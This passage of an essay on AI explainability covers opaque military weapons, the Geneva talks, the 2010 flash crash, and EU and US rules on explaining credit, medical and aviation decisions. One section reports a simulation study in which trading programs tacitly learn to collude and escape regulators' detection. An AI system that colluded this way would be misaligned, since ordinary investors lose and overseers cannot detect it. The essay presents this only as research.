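Wood would rather treat opaque weapons like combat dogs. Nobody can look inside a dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with one for a long time knows when it will and won't behave. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including one that means Buddy has found food and is trying to reach it first. He could describe the signs to a stranger, but the stranger wouldn't know what "faster and more frantic" meant without knowing how Buddy usually sniffs.

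The analogy rightly stresses the value of experience, but it leaves out some important differences. Unlike individual dogs, thousands of an army's weapons may run the same software and so share any flaw in it. An update can also change a weapon overnight in ways that a handler's experience doesn't cover. And the enemy will try to create situations that never arose in training, as KataGo's attackers did.

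Wood's example of a failure in teamwork is from 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. He argues that this could have happened even if the ship's combat system had been fully explainable. The facts support him, since the system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending. They needed a clearer display and better communication more than an explanation of how the software worked.

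Wood accepts that if the combat system itself had made the mistake, engineers would need to find the cause, and explanations would help them. His argument therefore leaves a strong reason to require explainability for engineering work, even if armies stop requiring it on the battlefield.

### Boothby's questions

Lawyers have to decide whether an army may use such a weapon at all. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, set out ten questions about this in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) and left most of them open.

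One question is whether a process that nobody can explain can count as discriminating between soldiers and civilians. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Boothby points out that the proportionality rule in the Pentagon's law of war manual raises a similar problem.

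The article concerns where an attack is aimed and what effects it has, and does not mention explanations. An opaque weapon could therefore satisfy it in principle, if people had good evidence that the weapon would hit military targets and that its effects would stay within limits.

Good test results may not be enough. Boothby worries that a system could reach right answers for wrong reasons in tests, then apply the same reasoning with disastrous results. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 independent cases without a mistake to claim that a weapon mistakes civilians for soldiers in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. But the enemy has some choice about which cases come up in battle, so that error rate may not hold there.

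Suppose a system identifies vehicles correctly 99.9% of the time in nine kinds of conditions and 60% of the time in a tenth. If testers give each kind equal weight, the system scores about 96%. An enemy who discovers the tenth kind will try to fight in it, where the system is right only 60% of the time. An average over typical conditions is useful against the weather, but the worst case matters more against an opponent, and nobody can calculate the worst case for a battlefield as Bowling's team did for poker. Boothby wants testers to have a list of everything that could make a system go wrong, including bias, deception by the AI and hacking. It is hard to see how they could know that their list was complete.

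He also argues that although people make mistakes too, their errors can be identified, understood and forgiven, and others can learn from them, whereas nobody may be able to find out in time what went wrong inside an AI system. This gives people too much credit, since they often invent reasons for what they did. Investigators can also learn more from records than he allows, as METR's study of the attack on Hugging Face suggests. But his point about time is a good one, because an enemy who finds a weapon's weakness can use it again the next day.

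Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. He imagines a scale from zero to ten, where a decision to use nuclear weapons might require a ten and other uses of force a high score. Governments would set the thresholds, and a commander could assume that any weapon issued to her was lawful within its stated limits. This is sensible, but the difficulty then falls on whoever has to measure the score. He also predicts that a state fighting for its survival will pursue any technology that could give it a large advantage, even if a strict reading of the law might prohibit it.

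### The talks in Geneva

Governments spent much of 2026 arguing about these words under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In July, the chair of the treaty's expert group circulated a draft. According to the ICRC, one paragraph prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires, and another required the operation of autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

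The group adopted its final report by consensus at the start of September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blames several states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text, but doesn't say which of them asked for this deletion. The group's report still requires human judgement and control, and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law of war.

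The dropped requirements may partly survive. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair explains that the group's measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That is close to what Wood thinks soldiers need. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, had argued in March that people can't adequately understand a weapon's effects unless the weapon is also predictable and explainable. This seems right for predictability but is less clear for explainability, since soldiers can often learn from tests what a weapon will do. But tests are weakest when an enemy is adapting, and an explanation might then be the only warning that the weapon will behave differently than it did in tests.

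When the treaty's parties met again in November, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia had already told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that on 21 November the parties agreed that experts would spend two years developing an instrument and would recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC called this a missed opportunity and again asked for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. No treaty requires a weapon's software to be explainable.

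### Twenty minutes in May 2010

Boothby also asks what happens when several AI systems feed into each other, so that people might be able to explain each system but not their combined behavior. Financial markets have had this problem for years, with programs much simpler than today's AI.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. That September, two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a reconstruction of the crash.

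Prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts at first. They don't like to hold large positions, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they began to sell. They then passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. The selling program sold faster because trading volume was high.

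A simple model shows how this can run out of control. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to m trades within a minute, including the original sale, before somebody buys it to keep. The program responds to those trades by selling another 0.09 × m contracts a minute later. If m is 5, each contract sold leads to 0.45 more, and the extra selling dies away. If m is 20, each leads to 1.8 more, and after five minutes the extra selling is about 19 times what it was. The extra selling grows whenever m is above 1/0.09, or about 11.

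Someone who tested the program on ordinary days would have found nothing wrong with it, because other traders would have kept most of what they bought. The value of m depends on how other firms' programs behave, so it doesn't appear in the selling program's code. The seller and those firms couldn't see each other's programs. Each rule may have been easy to explain, but nobody had predicted what the rules would do together.

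The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading if prices moved too far, which was a reasonable precaution for each firm but left the market with few buyers. Some sell orders were matched with placeholder bids of a cent or less, which firms had posted without expecting anyone to accept them. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

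CME, the exchange that runs the E-Mini market, disputed the regulators' emphasis on one seller, replying that the program had accounted for less than 9% of the trading while it ran. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing, which means placing large orders that he intended to cancel. They said his orders had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the following year. The regulators' detailed report, based on five months of investigation and nearly complete trading records, hadn't mentioned him.

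### Programs that learn to collude

The programs of 2010 mostly followed rules that people had written. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied trading programs that learn their own rules. In their simulations, several programs with private information about an asset's value learned by trial and error how much to trade. Nobody told them to cooperate and they couldn't exchange messages, but they learned to trade less aggressively than they would have if they were competing, and made larger profits as a result.

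An invented example shows why this is profitable. Two traders know that a share is $12 too cheap, and every thousand shares that either buys raises the price by $1. If they buy 4,000 each, the share is still $4 too cheap and each makes $16,000. This is the competitive result, because neither could make more by buying a different amount. If they buy only 3,000 each, the share is $6 too cheap and each makes $18,000. But either could make $20,250 by buying 4,500 while the other still bought 3,000, so something has to discourage them from buying more.

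Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which restraint can last. One occurs when the price clearly reflects what the informed traders are doing. The programs then learn to use the price to detect cheating. If it moves more than it would with everyone holding back, they trade aggressively for a while, which makes cheating unprofitable.

The second way, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity", requires no such threat. Suppose a program places a large order and loses money because of other people's random trades. It lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. If good luck had made the estimate too high instead, the program would have placed more large orders, and their results would soon have corrected it. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and several programs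 that learn in the same way can all start to trade too cautiously at once.

Regulators would find this hard to detect. Under competition law, they usually look for an agreement between firms, and here there is none. If they read one program's rules, they might find only that it places modest orders, which isn't suspicious by itself. In the second case, there is no threat to find. Ordinary investors still lose because the price is less accurate. In the example, it ends up $6 too low instead of $4.

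These results come from simulated markets, where the programs could learn for very long periods under stable conditions. Real markets change faster, so the results show that learned collusion is possible but not how common it is. A study of German petrol stations provides some evidence from outside finance. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only after both had apparently adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set their prices.

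### What a trading halt can do

The crash in E-Mini contracts ended with a five-second pause in trading. The exchange's software stopped trading automatically at 2:45:28, when it detected that further sales could push the price down too far. When trading resumed, more buyers appeared and prices began to recover. Nobody at the exchange knew at that moment why prices were falling, and regulators took nearly five months to work it out.

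Regulators have extended this idea since then. Trading in an American share now pauses for five minutes if the price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, the whole market usually stops for 15 minutes, as it did four times in March 2020. A halt resembles the monitors that take over from an opaque controller before a truck hits a wall. It requires only a price and a limit. Pausing is also fairly safe, because most investors can wait a few minutes to trade.

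Halts work by interrupting the programs' reactions to each other and giving people time to look at prices, but they don't establish what a share is worth. They can also make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before trading stops. In January 2016, China introduced halts triggered by market falls of 5% and 7%. The market hit both limits on the first trading day and again on the fourth, when trading lasted less than half an hour. The authorities suspended the scheme that evening.

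Armies have no equivalent of an exchange, which can halt trading for everyone. If two sides' autonomous weapons began to react to each other as the trading programs did, a side that stopped on its own might be destroyed.

Halts also do nothing about learned collusion, because programs that trade too cautiously don't cause sudden falls. To find it, a regulator would have to run several firms' programs together in a simulated market, force one to trade more aggressively, and see whether the others retaliated. This test would uncover threats of retaliation without anyone having to explain the programs. It would miss collusion that comes from bad learning, where no program retaliates, unless the regulator also compared the programs' profits with what competing traders would earn.

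## Which decisions the law allows without an explanation

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general rule that AI decisions must be explainable. In both, a lender must give reasons to someone it refuses, while a company can sell diagnostic software based mainly on its test results. These examples suggest that the law requires reasons when a decision grants or denies something to a named person, and test evidence when a device acts on nature.

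### A credit score in Vienna

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how she had been rated, the agency replied that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy allowed it to say no more. The information it did send suggested that she was creditworthy.

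Her claim rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

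The word "solely" seems to exempt any company whose employee signs off on the machine's decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this apparent exemption in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Lawyers had also disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, since the word appears only in its preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), recognising "a genuine right to an explanation". The judges reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Vredenburgh makes a similar argument on moral grounds.

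The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a plausible account that doesn't match what the system computed is not enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also held that complexity doesn't remove the duty to explain, so a lender whose neural network nobody can follow has the same duty as one that uses four readable rules.

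The Court of Justice of the European Union did not ban opaque models. It suggested that telling the person affected how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. A lender can find this out by changing the person's data and running the model again, without looking inside it.

Such an answer can be more useful than a list of contributions. In the earlier example of two credit models, SHAP attributed the rejection equally to the applicant's missed payments and her new job in both models. The statement "we would have accepted you without the missed payments" is true only of model B, so she learns from it whether a clean record would be enough. The lender still has to choose which changes to report, because most possible combinations would mean nothing to her.

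An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted the agency to disclose much more, including its formula and a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after. The woman could have used these to check the explanation herself. Under the ruling, an agency that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. She may therefore have to trust the regulator or court to check that the explanation is true.

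### The AI Act and its dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists such uses, including hiring, judging creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits and sorting emergency patients by urgency.

Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The instructions must include how accurate the system is and when it may fail. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Neither article requires the model itself to be interpretable. Article 15 also requires accuracy and robustness, so a developer can't substitute good test results for transparency.

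Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this also covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide by Agent Liability EU for organisations that use AI, points out that these organisations have to write the explanation themselves, from information in the developer's instructions.

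It isn't clear how detailed the explanation must be. Suppose an employer's system ranks 500 applicants and a manager interviews the top ten. The employer could tell the applicant in 200th place that the system ranked everyone and that the manager interviewed only the top ten. That explains the system's role but not why she came 200th, and she could reasonably argue that the ranking was the main element of the decision.

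This right is weaker than it looks because it applies before the Act's high-risk rules do. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in Chapter III of the Act, which include Articles 13 and 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act generally applies.

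On a literal reading, a borrower who was refused a loan could already invoke Article 86 in December 2026. But the rule that classes her lender's system as high-risk doesn't apply for another year, and neither does the developer's duty to supply the instructions. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so it owes her no explanation.

Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if the design changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes the organisations that use a system, so a bank that keeps its 2026 credit model unchanged might never have to explain a decision under Article 86. It would still have to explain one under the GDPR if the decision was automated. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if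 their design stays the same.

The list of uses in Annex III fits the proposed pattern well. It includes systems that decide which emergency patient to treat first, so a patient could ask for an explanation. Software that finds tumours on a scan generally falls under product rules, which Article 86 doesn't cover. Article 86 also exempts safety systems for road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

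### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used neural networks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to a statement of the specific principal reasons. The lender must either send the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, and it can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The duty is the same whether a person or a program made the decision.

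Some lenders score applicants by adding up points for each fact about them. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways such a lender can find the reasons for a denial. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each fact with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. It then reports the facts on which she fell furthest below that average. In this invented example, the pass mark is 140 and she scored 95.

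| Fact | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 45 | 40 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Income | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Existing debts | 35 | 35 | 40 |

She lost the most points on payment history when compared with applicants who barely passed, and on time in her job when compared with all applicants, by 25 points in each case. Both answers are true, and the commentary accepts both methods. It also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, so when a score uses dozens of facts, the two methods could produce quite different notices.

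The lender must disclose the factors it actually used, but it needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her. An American lender using model A or model B would therefore list missed payments and a new job, without telling her whether correcting one of them would be enough for approval. She would get more information under the EU court's suggestion.

When a lender uses a neural network, the reasons in the notice usually come from a post hoc method, and errors in that method could make the notice false. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules against many lenders, told lenders in Circular 2022-03 that the duty applies however complex the algorithm is, and that they must be able to validate the accuracy of post hoc explanations. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not tick reasons on a sample form if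 these don't accurately and specifically identify the real ones. Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) objected in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the second circular went beyond the law.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) says the withdrawal was not necessarily final, but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026. The trade magazine National Mortgage Professional reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the bureau issued a new Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026 with much the same message as the first circular. That report needs confirming, because the number and subject are suspiciously close to those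 of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03.

The circulars only interpreted the statute and Regulation B, so withdrawing them doesn't change what the law requires. A lender that can't work out why its model refused someone is still breaking the law, although the CFPB may now be less likely to act against it.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, and it doesn't require their makers to explain individual results to patients. In April 2018 it authorised the first software that could screen for an eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. The disease, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness. Its maker had tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. The software correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than a mild form of the disease and 89.5% of those without. Its output is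 an instruction to see a specialist or to come back in a year.

At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would miss about 25 of them and refer about 84 healthy people to a specialist. The specialist would quickly correct the mistaken referrals by examining the patients' eyes. Nobody would catch the missed cases until the next test, and a patient has no legal right to learn why the software found no disease.

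This is close to what London recommends, but the usual evidence is weaker than he wants. Makers get most AI devices onto the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often doesn't require a new trial on patients. To address the worry that software changes faster than drugs, the FDA lets a maker submit a plan describing which updates it intends to make and how it will test them. The maker can then make those updates without a new application.

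For some software, American law treats explanation and testing as alternatives. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program that advises doctors can avoid FDA review if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so doesn't have to rely mainly on them. A program that cites the patient's kidney test and the guideline it applied might qualify, but an opaque one generally needs review. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify even if it provides a good explanation, presumably because a doctor can't easily check such an analysis from a written reason.

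This exemption assumes that doctors who can check a recommendation will do so. The experiments with clinicians described earlier give some reason to doubt that.

### Why aviation asks for both

An aircraft's software acts on nature, so under the proposed pattern, test evidence should be enough. But the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also asks for explanations, probably because testing alone would take too long. Regulators expect manufacturers to keep failures that would destroy a large airliner below about one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would require about three billion hours without such a failure. All the world's airliners fly fewer than 100 million hours a year, so the test would take more than 30 years even if every one carried the new system.

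Engineers rely heavily on controlling how they write software. They trace every line of critical code back to a requirement and check that the code meets it. They can't do this with a neural network, because no single number in it corresponds to a requirement.

In guidance that it revised in 2024, EASA proposed a substitute called learning assurance. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data cover them, and give evidence that the network will work on cases it hasn't seen. EASA also asks that engineers and accident investigators get enough information to find out why a system behaved as it did, and that pilots get explanations that are timely and clear enough to act on.

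EASA accepts that people may not be able to understand an AI system's inner workings well enough. In that case, it expects developers to reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as with a monitor and a backup like those in the driverless truck. The guidance isn't binding, but in November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications based on it. Most of the AI Act's requirements for aircraft are to be introduced through aviation law, so these specifications will matter more to manufacturers than Articles 13 and 14 of the Act.

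### Banks and their supervisors

A bank that uses AI to estimate its losses owes its supervisor an explanation even when no customer is involved. The estimate helps determine how much capital the bank must hold to survive bad years, so the bank has an interest in keeping it low. The supervisor has to judge whether the model is sound or just produces the low estimates the bank wants. The model's past performance is a poor guide because severe banking crises are rare.

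The Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors, found in *Managing explanations* (2025) that most existing rules don't mention explainability. They imply it by requiring banks to document, validate and independently review their models. Banks that use complex AI models may be unable to meet these requirements. The institute also warns that the usual explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable.

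It concludes that supervisors may have to accept less explainability for better performance, provided that banks manage the risks. It suggests allowing models to determine capital only for certain types of risk, or setting a floor under their results. Suppose a standard formula requires a bank to hold €100 million in capital, and the bank's AI model calculates €50 million. With a floor of 72.5% of the standard amount, as in the international Basel III rules, the bank must hold at least €72.5 million. Like the maximum dose on the drug pump, the floor limits the damage from a wrong answer even if nobody understands the model.

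People who work in finance describe stricter treatment. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 of them, mostly in Europe, and asked them to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. The interviewees tended to treat accuracy and compliance as requirements for considering a system at all, while ease of understanding decided whether colleagues would adopt it. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that without explainability "you would just not get the approval".

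The European Central Bank's guide to internal models, revised in July 2025, accepts machine learning if a bank can explain the model adequately and the model's performance justifies its complexity. Two participants seem to have overstated the rule when they said that the central bank and the European Banking Authority don't allow black boxes in decision-making. A bank that believes the rule is that strict may use a less accurate model than its supervisor would have allowed.

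Evite and colleagues also heard about a bank in Asia that used an opaque model to offer credit cards on the basis of unusual data, such as how often customers used cash machines. The bank expanded its card business by 40%. Another participant from the region said that regulators there seldom asked how such models worked. The example shows that a bank can gain from using an opaque model where regulators seldom ask for reasons, but it doesn't show whether refused applicants could correct a mistake.

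Explanations that satisfy a supervisor may also be hard for the bank's own staff to follow. The person who described the Asian project had to translate SHAP charts into plain categories before colleagues could understand them, and others used language models for this. One warned that the resulting text might have little to do with the model's actual input. A lender that copied such text into a refusal letter would risk breaking the law on both sides of the Atlantic. The interviews are a small, informal sample, so they can't show how common these problems are.

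### Testing the pattern

| Decision | Who is owed an explanation | What it must contain | Can performance evidence replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated credit refusal, EU | The applicant, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied, and which of her data the lender used | No |
| Decision based on a high-risk system in Annex III, EU | The affected person, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
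| Credit refusal, US | The applicant | The specific principal reasons | No |
| Result of a diagnostic device, US | Nobody, for an individual result | Nothing about the individual result | Yes |
| Advice to a doctor from software outside FDA review | The doctor | The basis of the recommendation | Yes, if the maker goes through FDA review |
| Machine learning in aircraft, EASA's guidance | Engineers, investigators and pilots | Causes of behaviour for the first two, usable reasons for pilots | No, though other safeguards can make up for gaps |
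| Bank's capital model | The supervisor | Enough to validate and review the model | Partly, with limits on its use |

The pattern holds for credit, for most of Annex III and for diagnostic devices. Aviation and bank capital are exceptions, since decisions in these fields don't allocate anything to a named person. In both, the events that matter most are too rare for tests to be conclusive. The exemption for doctors' software is a third exception, because it lets an explanation replace test evidence for a decision about a patient's body.

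An American employer can usually reject a job applicant without giving a reason, whether or not it used AI. Banks are generally forbidden to tell a customer that they have reported him to the authorities for suspected money laundering, since a guilty customer could move his money. The AI Act excludes systems that detect financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit, so Article 86 doesn't entitle customers to an explanation when these systems block their payments.

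Most of these rules are better described as requiring an explanation when someone has a power they can't use properly without one. The borrower can contest the refusal, the supervisor can reject the model and the investigator can have the aircraft's design changed. The rejected American job applicant usually has no right to a reconsideration, so reasons would serve little legal purpose. If she suspects discrimination, she can sue, and the employer may then have to give its reasons in court.

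Criminal sentencing fits neither description. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge considered Eric Loomis's score from COMPAS, the secret commercial tool that Rudin criticises, before sentencing him to prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose formula he wasn't allowed to see. The state's supreme court ruled against him in 2016. It allowed judges to consider such scores if they come with written warnings about their limits and don't determine the sentence. It also noted that Loomis could check the answers and public records behind his score. He could therefore correct a mistake in his data but not dispute how the formula had used them. By contrast, an American refused a credit card is entitled to the main reasons.
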